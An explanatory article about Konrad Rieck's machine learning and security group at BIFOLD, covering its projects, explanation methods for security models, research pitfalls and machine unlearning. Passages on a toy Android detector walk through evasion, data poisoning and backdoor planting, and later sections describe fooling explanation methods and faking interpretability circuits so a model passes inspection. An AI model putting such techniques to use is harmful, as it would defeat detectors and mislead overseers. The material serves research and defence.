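# Konrad Rieck's machine learning and security group at BIFOLD

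## The research group and the basic ideas of machine learning security

Machine Learning and Security is a research group at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), led by the computer scientist Konrad Rieck. It is part of the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), a centre for research on artificial intelligence. The group combines machine learning and computer security. In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. Computer security means protecting computers and data from people who want to misuse them. According to its website, the group builds systems that learn to detect attacks and find security flaws, and also looks for ways to attack and defend learning systems.

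BIFOLD's profile page, *Prof. Dr. Konrad Rieck*, lists four papers that give a fair idea of the range of the group's work. One from 2020 compares methods for explaining a security model's decisions, and one from 2022 critiques how security researchers use machine learning. Of the two from 2023, one is about removing features and labels from a trained model, and the other is about fooling the software that assigns reviewers to scientific papers.

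### From Braunschweig to Berlin

Rieck worked at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST, the University of Göttingen and TU Braunschweig before coming to Berlin. Rieck started there on 1 January 2023, according to BIFOLD's *Welcome Prof. Dr. Konrad Rieck* (2023). In early November 2022, BIFOLD still introduced Rieck as a fellow of the institute from TU Braunschweig, but a TU Berlin job advertisement of 16 December, *Research Assistant (PostDoc)* (2022), already refers to a new chair headed by Rieck.

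In April 2026, BIFOLD made Rieck one of its three deputy directors, alongside Begüm Demir, who works on satellite data, and Alexander Meyer, a heart surgeon (BIFOLD, 2026). Rieck was also program chair of the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) in 2025 and 2026, the second time with Rachel Cummings of Columbia University.

The move complicates credit, because a reader who finds the papers on BIFOLD's pages could easily assume they were all written in Berlin. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, by Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), appeared at a conference in 2020. Three of its four authors, including Rieck, gave TU Braunschweig as their affiliation, and the fourth, Christian Wressnegger, was at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). The acknowledgements list funding from the German research ministry under the project name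 BIFOLD, so the institute's funding reached the group more than two years before the chair existed.

*Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) lists the same affiliations, Braunschweig for three authors and KIT for Wressnegger. Alexander Warnecke presented it at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2023, when Rieck had been in Berlin for eight weeks.

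*No more Reviewer #2* (Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues, 2023), which describes the reviewer-assignment attack, lists Rieck and Jonas Möller at TU Berlin. Its joint first authors, Thorsten Eisenhofer and Erwin Quiring, were at Ruhr University Bochum, and Quiring also had a post at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. The other two authors were Doreen Riepel, also of Bochum, and Thorsten Holz of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. Eisenhofer presented the paper in August 2023 and joined the Berlin group as a postdoctoral researcher about three weeks later. Many of these collaborations follow older ties. Machine Learning and Security's *Research Team* lists both Quiring and Wressnegger as past members.

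### What the group works on

The group divides its research into three areas. In one of them, "adversarial machine learning", it studies how people can mislead or corrupt learning systems and how to make the systems withstand this. Recent examples are two papers from 2025, one on manipulating AI weather forecasts and the other on inputs for which the same model gives different answers depending on the numerical software it runs on.

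"Intelligent security systems" covers the use of machine learning for defence: detecting attacks, analysing malicious software (malware) and finding vulnerabilities in code. This is the oldest line of work. In December 2025 Rieck and former colleagues received a test-of-time award for CUJO, a system from 2010 that detects web pages that attack their visitors. Some of the newer work is sceptical. In a 2026 paper on large language models that search code for flaws, the researchers found that the great technical effort behind these models is not always worthwhile.

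The remaining line of research, "novel attacks and defenses", covers all kinds of weaknesses, including those in systems that do not use machine learning. In 2025, for instance, the group showed that virtual backgrounds in video calls can leak enough pixels to reconstruct objects in the room behind the speaker.

Three projects extend this research. ALISON (2023 to 2026) studies attacks on real objects such as programs, rather than on the numbers that a model computes from them. DISTEL (2026 to 2029) compares how language models behave across versions, software and hardware. AMIRA (2027 to 2030) studies attacks that produce false explanations of a model's inner workings.

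### Why study attacks

MALFOY, short for Machine Learning for Offensive Computer Security, is the project that most fully shows the group's approach. The European Research Council (ERC) funds it with a Consolidator Grant that runs from 2023 to 2027. Rieck won the grant while still in Braunschweig, and TU Braunschweig's *Prof. Konrad Rieck receives ERC Consolidator Grant* (2022) gives its value as almost €2 million over five years.

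The project starts from the idea that attackers and defenders respond to each other in a continuing cycle, so a defender who has studied only defences will be unprepared for each new attack. Yet researchers had used machine learning almost exclusively for defence. *Boosting cybersecurity against AI-based attacks*, the project's summary in the EU research database CORDIS, states the neglected question as "how would a hacker use machine learning?" The group plans to connect learning algorithms to tools that attackers already use, such as programs that search for weak spots. The algorithm proposes something to try, the tool returns the result, and the algorithm improves. The group then plans to base defences on what the attacks reveal.

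CORDIS's progress report to mid-2025, *Machine Learning for Offensive Computer Security*, describes mixed results. The team developed the first fully automatic method for generating web attack strings that execute as code in many different places on a page, which experts previously had to write by hand. Experiments on program memory did not give the expected results, and the team changed direction. The team also surveyed 12 million internet domains and found that about 150,000 had gaps in a mechanism that protects email against forged senders. The survey is useful, but it looks more like a study of careless configuration than of machine learning used for hacking.

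In a field experiment from August 2026 with 7,700 participants, the group and its co-authors found that phishing emails written by AI were three times as effective as generic ones, at almost no cost.

Such research could give attackers new tools. The project has an ethical advisory board, and the researchers report each weakness to the affected parties before publishing. Early reporting protects people when someone can fix the flaw, but it does less when the attack exploits human trust, as phishing does. In those cases, the value of warning people has to justify publication.

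### A small malware detector

One example can introduce most of the field's vocabulary. An Android app has to request permission before it can send text messages or read the phone's identity, and the list of requests comes with the app. A program can therefore read the list without running the app and try to judge from it whether the app is malicious. In 2014, Daniel Arp, Rieck and three colleagues published Drebin, a detector that used permissions along with other properties of an app.

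A *feature* is one measured property of an input. Here each permission is a feature, with the value 1 if the app requests it and 0 if it does not. A *label* is the correct answer attached to a training example: 1 for malicious, 0 for benign. A very small detector might use three features, the permissions SEND_SMS, READ_PHONE_STATE and INTERNET. It multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the resulting score s into a probability p that the app is malicious:

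s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are 2, 1 and −2 and the constant is −1.5. An app that secretly sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, a common Android fraud, might request the first two permissions but not the third. Its score would be 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82, so a detector that flags apps with a probability above 0.5 would catch it.

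The negative weight for INTERNET resembles a result from practice. Warnecke and colleagues examined a neural network trained on Drebin's data and found this permission among the features that characterised several benign apps, although malicious apps often request it too.

The *loss* measures how far the predictions are from the labels. A common choice is −ln p for a malicious app and −ln(1 − p) for a benign one. The fraudulent app has a loss of 0.20. If the detector had given it a probability of only 0.38 of being malicious, the loss would have been 0.97. Training searches for weights that make the combined loss over all the examples small.

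The search uses the *gradient*, the direction and rate at which a quantity changes when something it depends on changes slightly. For this detector, the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight is (p − y)x, where y is the label and x is the value of the feature. The fraudulent app has y = 1, so the gradient is −0.18 for both permissions it requests and zero for INTERNET. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the weights for those two permissions rise a little. A real detector is trained the same way but has far more weights. The network in the explanation study had two inner layers of 200 units each and was trained on three quarters of a collection of 129,013 apps.

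### Ways to attack it

Whether such a detector is secure depends on who is attacking. A *threat model* is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The fraudster wants the detector to accept the app and the app to still send its messages. The fraudster may be able to alter the app as much as necessary but not influence the training data. An attacker with *white-box* access knows the model's internal parameters, here the weights. An attacker with *black-box* access can only submit apps and read the verdicts, but can use enough of those verdicts as labels to train an imitation of the detector. Researchers also call explanation methods white-box or black-box, depending on whether the methods need the model's parameters.

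An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make the model get it wrong. The attacker changes the input while the weights stay fixed, which is the reverse of training. The gradient is useful here too, and with respect to the features, the gradient of the score is the list of weights: 2, 1 and −2. Dropping SEND_SMS would lower the score by 2, but it would also end the fraud. Requesting INTERNET lowers the score by the same amount without interfering with the fraud. The new score is −0.5, the probability falls to 0.38, and the app passes while still sending the same messages.

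The example also shows why attacks on security systems differ from the better-known attacks on image recognition. An attacker can shift many pixels in a photograph by amounts too small to see, but an app either requests a permission or does not, and it must still work after any change. Researchers call the numbers that a model receives the *feature space* and the real objects behind them the *problem space*, and a change that is easy in the feature space may be impossible in the problem space.

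*Poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data to change what the model learns. Suppose someone labels the fraudulent app as benign. Then y is 0, the gradient for its two permissions becomes +0.82, and training lowers both weights by more than four times as much as the correct label would have raised them. One false label among a hundred thousand will rarely matter, so the attacker needs many false labels or well-chosen ones.

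A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. To plant one, an attacker could add malicious apps to the training data that are labelled benign and all request the same obscure permission. The detector learns to treat this permission as a strong sign of harmlessness. Since hardly any ordinary app requests it, routine tests show nothing unusual, and the attacker can later add it to any malicious app to make it look harmless. Clean training data does not rule out backdoors. In December 2024, according to Machine Learning and Security's *News and Updates*, the group presented a way to implant them in the hardware that runs a model, such as graphics processors.

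### An opponent who adapts

Ordinary prediction assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones, but malware authors change their programs when a detector catches them. The network trained on Drebin's data classified 98.0% of the test apps correctly and caught 92.4% of the malicious ones. Those figures are averages over apps that already existed when the researchers trained it. They do not guarantee that the network will catch the next malicious app, whose author may have tried twenty versions against the detector and released the one that passed.

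Test results can mislead even before an opponent reacts. In the 2022 critique, Arp and colleagues from Berlin, Braunschweig, Karlsruhe and London examined 30 papers from leading security conferences between 2010 and 2020 and found methodological pitfalls throughout. In one case study, which BIFOLD's *Cybersecurity under scrutiny* (2022) summarises, the problem was that researchers merge apps from official stores, where malware is rarer, with apps from less protected sources. State-of-the-art detectors then tended to rely on where an app came from instead of on what made it malicious. An attacker might evade such a detector by getting malware into an official store, without using gradients to craft an attack.

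At SaTML in March 2026, Arp, by then at TU Wien, and colleagues from several other institutions presented a paper that identifies five more factors affecting the reliability of such evaluations. According to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions*, they also propose a method for assembling more trustworthy collections of Android apps.

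## What counts as a good explanation of a security model's decision

A detector that has learned to recognise app stores instead of malware can still do well in tests. To notice the mistake, its developer has to know which features led to a decision. By 2019 researchers had several methods for identifying these features, mostly developed for image recognition, but the methods often gave conflicting explanations. Warnecke and colleagues compared six of these methods on security systems and proposed criteria for choosing between them.

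All six produce a *relevance vector*, which has one number for each input feature. The number is positive if the feature counted towards the prediction and negative if it counted against it. The vector explains a single decision, not how the model works as a whole.

### Six methods

The simplest method, Gradients, defines a feature's relevance as the gradient of the model's output with respect to that feature. For the small malware detector in the previous section, the gradients are the model's weights, which are 2 for SEND_SMS, 1 for READ_PHONE_STATE and −2 for INTERNET. The fraudulent app therefore gets a relevance of −2 for INTERNET even though it does not request that permission, because the gradient measures how the output would change if it did.

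Integrated Gradients (IG) compares the input x with a baseline x′, often a list of zeros. It moves from the baseline to the input in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the fraudulent app's score, IG gives attributions of 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 3, the difference between the app's score of 1.5 and the −1.5 of an app that requests nothing. In a neural network, the gradient varies with the input and can be almost zero where the network is already certain. IG adds up the gradients along the whole path, so it also covers the part where the output rose.

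Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards. A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which combines the outputs of the layer before it. LRP divides the network's output among the units that contributed to it, then divides each unit's share among the units before that, until it reaches the features. The total has to stay the same in all L layers:

Σᵢ rᵢ⁽¹⁾ = Σᵢ rᵢ⁽²⁾ = … = Σᵢ rᵢ⁽ᴸ⁾

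In practice the totals differ slightly because the calculation includes a small constant to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, as Warnecke (2024) explains in the doctoral thesis *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning*.

Gradients, IG and LRP are white-box methods, while LIME, SHAP and LEMNA are black-box methods that need only the model's output. LIME makes many copies of the input (500 in this study), sets randomly chosen features to zero in each and records the model's output. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and takes the coefficients as the features' relevance. SHAP does the same with different weights, chosen so that the result approximates Shapley values, which in game theory divide a payout fairly among players according to what each adds to every possible group of the others. LEMNA, which Guo and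 colleagues designed for security, fits a mixture of linear models. It can also push neighbouring features towards similar relevance, which makes sense for program code.

### Testing an explanation by removing features

The researchers rebuilt four systems from the literature. Drebin+ is the neural network trained on Drebin's Android apps. Mimicus+ classifies PDF files by 135 yes-or-no features, such as whether they contain JavaScript. DAMD reads the raw instructions of an Android app, which can number more than 500,000. VulDeePecker looks for security flaws in snippets of C and C++ code, each cut to 50 tokens (names, symbols and operators). The rebuilt systems were 91% to 99% accurate, similar to the originals.

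On VulDeePecker the six methods all picked different top features. One snippet copies 100 characters into a space meant for 50. IG attributed the alarm to an earlier command that fills the source text. LIME attributed it to the copying command and counted the earlier one as evidence against a flaw. A programmer would probably prefer LIME's answer, because the flaw is in the copying command. But the network may have raised the right alarm for a bad reason, in which case a good explanation has to reveal that reason.

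Warnecke and colleagues tested explanations against the network's behaviour. They set the k most relevant features to zero and recorded the score the network then gave its original verdict. They call this score *descriptive accuracy*. The name is a little confusing, because a good explanation makes the score fall quickly as k increases.

For example, the detector gives the fraudulent app a 0.82 probability of being malicious, and IG ranks SEND_SMS first and READ_PHONE_STATE second. Removing SEND_SMS lowers the probability to 0.38, and removing both permissions lowers it to 0.18. If an explanation had ranked the two in the opposite order, the probability would have fallen to 0.62 and then 0.18. The area under the curve, divided by the number of removals, is 0.44 for the right order and 0.56 for the wrong one.

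The table gives the averages over the four real systems. Its sparsity and overlap columns belong to criteria explained below.

| Method | Area under accuracy curve (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between repeated runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.30 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
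| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

IG and LRP were clearly the most accurate overall. On DAMD they were the only methods whose top features had much effect on the model's decision. But access to the model's parameters did not always help. Gradients did slightly worse than LIME on average, and on VulDeePecker LIME had the best score, though the difference between its 0.571 and IG's 0.574 is too small to mean much.

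### The other five criteria

An analyst can only check a limited number of features, so a useful explanation is *sparse*, meaning most of its relevance values are close to zero. For one malicious app in DAMD, LRP gave 14 features a relevance above 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 2,048 for LEMNA. A sparse explanation is of little use unless it is also accurate, since a method could pick out a few meaningless features.

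A method is *complete* if it produces a usable explanation for every possible input. Black-box methods have trouble with this because they learn from how the verdict changes across altered copies of the input. If the verdict never changes, they have nothing to learn from, and in one such case SHAP returned only zeros. The researchers found that a different verdict for 5% of the copies can be enough. In Drebin+, 97% of the malicious apps reached this threshold, but only 31% of the benign apps did (the paper's appendix gives the benign figure as 24% in one place and 33% in another). Removing a few suspicious features makes a malicious app look harmless, but removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. The problem therefore matters a great deal to someone investigating why a detector let an app through, but less to an analyst who only wants to understand alarms.

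*Stability* means that a method gives the same explanation every time it runs on the same input. The white-box methods are deterministic, so they are always stable. The researchers ran the black-box methods three times on the same inputs and compared the top ten features, or the top fifty for DAMD. No black-box method reached an average overlap of 0.5 on any system. On DAMD, LIME's overlap was 0.04, or two features out of fifty.

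For *efficiency*, the researchers required only that explanations not delay an expert's work. LEMNA failed this test, taking about an hour for the largest app in DAMD. The paper's summary gives "less than 50 ms" for both IG and LRP, but its own table gives an average of 0.3 seconds for IG. In that table IG was slower than LIME, although LIME's time excludes making and classifying the altered copies.

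The last criterion is *robustness*, which means that an attacker should not be able to make the explanation misrepresent the model's real reasons. Warnecke and colleagues did not measure this and relied on published attacks. Some of these change the model's decision but keep the explanation, while others do the reverse. One attack targets LIME and SHAP, which query the model with altered copies of an input. These copies look unlike ordinary inputs, so a dishonest operator can recognise them and have a different, innocent-looking model answer them. Most of the attacks on white-box methods came from image recognition, where tiny changes are possible, and would need adapting to programs and documents. The researchers concluded that none of the methods is robust, so their ranking of the methods on this criterion has little basis.

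They recommended IG and LRP for anyone with access to the model's parameters and LIME for everyone else. Another option without that access is to train a copy of the model on its outputs and explain the copy's decisions. When they tried this with LRP, the top ten features overlapped with those for the original model by about 70% on Drebin+ and 55% on Mimicus+.

### Problems with the accuracy test

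Setting features to zero can create inputs that nobody would submit. An Android app without its launcher entry has no icon to start it, and a program in which hundreds of instructions do nothing would probably not run. The training data contained nothing like these inputs, so the network's score may fall because the input is strange, even if the removed features were not the reason for the verdict.

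Warnecke discusses this objection, which comes from Hooker and colleagues, and their remedy, which is to remove the relevant features, retrain the model and measure how much worse it performs. But this tests a new model, which may rely on different features from the original. Mimicus+, for example, has two features that both count JavaScript elements. If one were removed, a retrained network could rely on the other, and the removed feature would seem unimportant even if the original network had depended on it.

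Using zeros may also favour IG, whose baseline is often zero. The gap between IG and LRP is only 0.023, so their order is weak evidence of which is better. The use of zeros is less likely to explain the gap between IG and the black-box methods, because LIME and SHAP also work by setting features to zero.

The other studies that Warnecke reviews have mixed findings. Yeh and colleagues used a different measure and also found that methods such as IG and LRP did better. Adebayo and colleagues found that some explanation methods give the same results even after all of a network's parameters are replaced with random numbers. They also planted false clues in training data and found that many methods sometimes missed them. An explanation that shows no suspicious features therefore does not prove that a model is sound.

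None of the six criteria tests whether explanations help people make better decisions. The researchers' experience with VulDeePecker suggests that this omission matters. Even with the best explanation methods, they found the highlighted tokens hard to use, partly because an analyst reads the original code while the network receives a shortened version with placeholders for names and numbers.

### Artefacts in the training data

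The explanations were still good enough to show that the systems had learned *artefacts*, quirks of a dataset that predict the label but are unrelated to the task. Mimicus+ relied heavily on JavaScript, which is reasonable, since 88% of the malicious PDF files contained it and only 6% of the benign ones did. But it also used the number of trailer sections, a routine part of the file format. Drebin+ treated the INTERNET permission, a touchscreen requirement and a launcher entry as signs of a harmless app, although these are common in malware too. VulDeePecker gave weight to brackets and semicolons.

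The paper concludes that all four systems had artefacts, but its discussion of DAMD describes only sensible behaviour. In every sample of the GoldDream malware family, for instance, the explanations pointed to the same sequence of instructions, which intercepts text messages and phone calls.

Thousands of explanations are too many to read, so Warnecke later developed a method for selecting them. It keeps the most typical and most unusual relevance vectors, then repeatedly shows the one that differs most from those already seen. Using this method, Warnecke found another weakness in Mimicus+. A feature that counts digits in a document's ID was present in 82% of the benign files and 3% of the malicious ones, so an attacker might get past the detector by adding digits to the ID.

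The four researchers then joined four others to examine how common such problems are. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), the critique of 30 security papers mentioned in the previous section, appeared at a conference in 2022. It lists ten pitfalls, from unrepresentative data to missing comparisons with simple methods. Two reviewers checked each paper independently, and a third helped settle disputes. Every paper had at least three pitfalls. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of them at least partly, and in 73% the researchers had used information in training that would not be available in practice. The team also wrote to 135 of the papers' authors, and all 49 who replied agreed that their work might suffer from at least one pitfall.

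In four case studies, the team measured how much difference this makes. In the Android study, they first combined benign apps from Google's store with malware from Chinese stores, then used malware from Google's store instead. The share of malware that Drebin caught fell from 96% to 85%, while its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The web address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app.

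Arp and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to VulDeePecker across its whole training set. A placeholder for a number was among the ten most relevant tokens in 71% of the snippets, and an opening bracket in 61%. They suspected that the network used buffer sizes, some of which occur almost only in harmless code, but this is doubtful because the placeholders hide the actual sizes. A comparison with a much simpler model is more convincing. A linear classifier that only checks which short runs of tokens occur in a snippet found 96% of the flaws, while VulDeePecker found 82% at the same false-alarm rate.

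A study of software that identifies programmers by their style is relevant to the dispute about removing features. The data came from a programming contest in which many participants pasted the same personal template into every solution, including code they never used. When the team deleted the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained, accuracy fell by only 6% to 7%. The test without retraining showed that the original models relied heavily on the templates, and retraining showed that a model could do almost as well without them.

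In the remaining case, a detector of network attacks used 115 features and a collection of neural networks. It caught 88.2% of the attack traffic, while a simple rule that flagged unusual numbers of packets per ten seconds caught 99.6%, with both allowed one false alarm per thousand harmless packets. The recorded attack was so conspicuous that the data could not show whether the complicated system was worthwhile.

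### Language models and code metrics

The group has since raised the same doubts about large language models. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) tested five models that other researchers developed for working with code. They trained each model further on PrimeVul, a collection of about 225,000 C and C++ functions, of which 6,062 contain security flaws. For comparison, they trained ordinary classifiers on 23 simple counts, such as the number of loops, local variables and goto statements.

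The best language model, UniXcoder, had an F1 score of 20.7, compared with 20.3 for the simple counts and 4.4 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The number of local variables alone achieved over 90% of the performance of all 23 counts together. Adding the counts to the language models changed their scores by less than 0.14 points on average, which suggests that the models already had this information.

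To find out whether the models used the counts, the team had to change the code and see how the predictions responded. This time they avoided unnatural inputs by taking earlier and later versions of each function from the project's history, so every change was one a programmer had made. Changes in the counts explained 42% of the variation in UniXcoder's predictions, 38% for a model called PDBERT and 25% for LineVul. Real edits alter many things at once, so some of this may be due to other changes made at the same time.

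The figure was close to zero for the two largest models, which have about 7 billion parameters each. Weissberg and colleagues think these models probably used other simple features, because both scored lower than UniXcoder, and a deeper analysis should have led to better results. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not show that it is correct.

The results also depend on the test, which showed each model a single function without the rest of the program. Many flaws are impossible to recognise that way. The five models date from 2022 to 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger systems of late 2026, which can search a whole project and run its code. The study's advice to include a simple baseline still applies to these systems, and the baseline it used takes ten minutes to train.

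### False explanations

Robustness was the only criterion the group did not measure in 2020. It is the subject of the AMIRA project, which the group will run with KIT and Imperial College London from 2027. AMIRA deals with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers in this field often look for circuits, which are small groups of connected parts that carry out a specific task.

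Rieck's group, which advertised a doctoral position for AMIRA in November 2026, says the project will investigate how attackers can manipulate models and inputs so that researchers find fabricated circuits. Rieck and several co-authors have already shown that an attacker can manipulate feature visualisations, images that are supposed to show what a part of a network responds to. If circuits are as easy to fake, a developer could pass an inspection with a model that works quite differently from what the inspectors see. The project is also meant to produce ways to detect such attacks and protect models against them.

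## What it means to remove features and labels from a trained model

An explanation can show that a model has learned something it should not have. When Warnecke applied the Gradients method to a spam filter, the features included people's first and last names and postal codes from the training emails. Such a filter might treat people with certain names differently, and anyone with a copy could learn whose emails were in the data.

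The most reliable remedy is to correct the data and retrain the model. But retraining can be expensive, and the operator may no longer have the data because European privacy law limits how long companies can keep it. *Machine unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if some training data had been different or absent. In their 2023 unlearning paper, Warnecke and colleagues extended this from whole training examples to individual features and labels.

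### Why deleting whole examples is not enough

Deleting whole examples makes sense for a face recognition system, where each photograph shows one person who may ask for its removal. But if a celebrity's home address has leaked into thousands of social media posts, the operator would have to delete every post, and the model would lose everything else it had learned from them.

The best-known method for deleting examples, by Bourtoule and colleagues, is *sharding*. It splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers by majority vote. To delete an example, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 shards, this takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining every model.

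The advantage disappears when many examples change. If n changes fall at random among 20 shards, the average number of untouched shards is 20 × 0.95ⁿ. For 150 changes this is about 0.009, so there is a 99% chance that every model needs retraining. This holds for a dataset of any size, even one with millions of posts.

The group's method can replace a feature's value or a label, or remove a feature entirely. To remove a feature, it sets the value to zero in all the training data, updates the model and then deletes the unused input. This works for the small malware detector described earlier and for many neural networks, because they start by computing weighted sums, and a zero adds nothing to a sum. Text generators need changes to both features and labels, because each character is a label when the model learns to predict it and a feature when the model predicts what follows.

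### Two ways to update a model

The method uses *influence functions*, which come from statistics and measure how much a fitted model depends on a particular data point. Let θ* be the model's parameters after training, L the total loss, z an original example and z̃ its corrected version. Now imagine shifting weight gradually from z to z̃. At t = 0 the model has the original data, and at t = 1 the correction is complete. In between, training would choose the parameters θₜ that minimise

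L(θ) + t ℓ(z̃, θ) − t ℓ(z, θ)

where ℓ is the loss on one example. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

∇L(θₜ) + t [∇ℓ(z̃, θₜ) − ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)] = 0

The gradient of L is also zero at θ*, where training ended. Close to that point it is roughly H(θₜ − θ*), where H is the *Hessian*, a matrix that describes how fast the gradient changes as the parameters change. Substituting this, evaluating the other gradients at θ* and setting t = 1 gives the *second-order update*:

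θ_new ≈ θ* − H⁻¹ [∇ℓ(z̃, θ*) − ∇ℓ(z, θ*)]

If several examples change, their gradient differences add up. The *first-order update* replaces the inverse Hessian with a small number τ, the unlearning rate:

θ_new = θ* − τ [∇ℓ(z̃, θ*) − ∇ℓ(z, θ*)]

Suppose a model with a single parameter θ learns the mean of 2, 4 and 9, using half the squared distance as the loss, so θ = 5. The 9 should have been a 3. The gradient for each number is θ minus that number, which is 5 − 9 = −4 for the original and 5 − 3 = 2 for the correction, a difference of 6. Each number contributes 1 to the Hessian, so H is 3. The second-order update changes θ by −6/3 = −2, to 3, which is the mean of 2, 4 and 3. The first-order update with τ = 0.1 changes θ by −0.6, to 4.4; with τ = 1/3, it would also give 3.

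The second-order update is exact here because the loss is quadratic, so its curvature is the same everywhere. For most models the curvature varies, so the update is an approximation that gets worse as the correction gets larger.

The Hessian also takes a lot of computation and memory. For a model with 3.3 million parameters, it would have about 11 trillion entries, so the researchers approximated its effect through repeated calculations on samples of the data, without storing the matrix. The first-order update needs only the gradients of the examples that change. It is much faster and works even if the rest of the data is gone, but someone has to find a good value for τ.

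### Certified unlearning

Ideally, nobody should be able to tell an updated model from a retrained one. Warnecke and colleagues define this in terms of probabilities. Let U be the model after unlearning and R the model after retraining on the corrected data. Unlearning is *(ε, δ)-certified* if, for every set T of possible models,

P(U ∈ T) ≤ e^ε P(R ∈ T) + δ

P(R ∈ T) ≤ e^ε P(U ∈ T) + δ

The experiments used ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. With these values, if retraining produces a model in a given set half the time, unlearning must do so between 44% and 56% of the time.

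The definition requires randomness. Without it, training a simple model always produces the same parameters. If unlearning missed them by a millionth, the set containing only the retrained model would have a probability of 1 under retraining and 0 under unlearning. The researchers therefore add a random term to the loss before the original training, which shifts the minimum by a random amount. A shift that is large compared with the error of the update hides that error. An operator who did not add the random term before the original training cannot certify the model later.

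The operator needs a limit on the error to choose the amount of noise, so the proof requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction and has exactly one minimum. The gradient on the corrected data is zero only at that minimum, so its length, the *gradient residual*, limits how far the updated model can be from the retrained one. The loss of a deep network can have many minima and flat regions, so an updated network can have a small gradient and still be far from the retrained one.

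The conference paper's bound on the residual of the second-order update is missing a factor of n, the number of training examples. Warnecke's doctoral thesis includes this factor, which is needed because the proof sums changes in curvature over the whole dataset. The correct bound is therefore much looser for large datasets than the one in the paper.

The researchers did not use this limit because its constants are hard to calculate. Instead, they tried 100 combinations of features and set the noise to about 32 times the largest residual. This gives a realistic idea of how much certification reduces accuracy, but it guarantees nothing for a new request with a larger residual.

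### Removing names and other sensitive features

The first experiment used logistic regression, the type of model in the malware example, on four datasets. The researchers removed personal names from a spam filter and web addresses from an Android malware detector. In an income-prediction dataset, they replaced the marital status, sex and race of randomly chosen people with zeros, and did the same with age, sex and body mass index in a diabetes dataset.

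The second-order update came closest to retraining. Its gradient residual was about a tenth of the other methods' on three of the datasets. With the noise needed for certification, its accuracy stayed close to that of retraining for up to about 60 changed features, while most of the other methods lost accuracy at 20 or fewer. Beyond about 60 features, accuracy fell sharply for the spam filter and the malware detector, which have thousands of features.

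Most of this loss came from the noise. Without it, changing 120 features lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset, for both logistic regression and a small neural network. An operator can therefore remove sensitive features with little loss of accuracy, but loses much more by adding the noise needed for a guarantee.

The paper's reported speed-ups contain an error. The table shows the times for removing 100 features from the malware detector, along with the reported speed-ups and the speed-ups calculated from the paper's runtimes. *Fine-tuning* here means training the existing model for one more pass over the corrected data.

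| Method | Runtime | Reported speed-up | Speed-up from the runtimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 6.82 s | – | – |
| Sharding, 5 shards | 1.51 s | 2× | 4.5× |
| Fine-tuning | 1.03 s | 6× | 6.6× |
| Second-order update | 0.63 s | 4× | 10.8× |
| First-order update | 0.02 s | 90× | about 340× |

Rounding cannot explain the last row, since even a time of 0.025 seconds would give a factor of 273. The mistake makes the method look worse than it was, at least for this dataset. The paper's text also swaps the figures for sharding and fine-tuning, and the thesis repeats both problems. On the spam data, the second-order update took 5.42 seconds and retraining took 1.52, so the update saved no time, although the paper reports that the first-order update was 38 times faster than retraining.

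### Erasing a telephone number

For the second experiment, the researchers inserted many copies of a sentence containing a made-up telephone number into *Alice in Wonderland* and trained a text generator with 3.3 million parameters on the result. The model learned to complete the sentence with that number. To remove the number, they replaced it in the data with words from the book and applied the updates. After one such correction, with "under the mouse" as the replacement, the model continued "My telephone number is" with "the book!"

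They measured success by *exposure*, which comes from *The Secret Sharer* (2018), a study of memorisation by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. It ranks the secret among all possible sequences of the same length by how likely the model is to produce them:

exposure = log₂ |Q| − log₂ rank

Here |Q| is the number of possible sequences. The most likely sequence has rank 1, so it has the maximum exposure, log₂ |Q|. There are 100,000 possible five-digit sequences, so the maximum is about 16.6, but the paper reports 43.

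| Digits | Maximum exposure | Original model | After fine-tuning | After either update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.6 | 43 | 39 | 0 |
| 10 | 33.2 | 70 | 31 | 0 |
| 15 | 49.8 | 109 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 66.4 | 99 | 57 | 0 |

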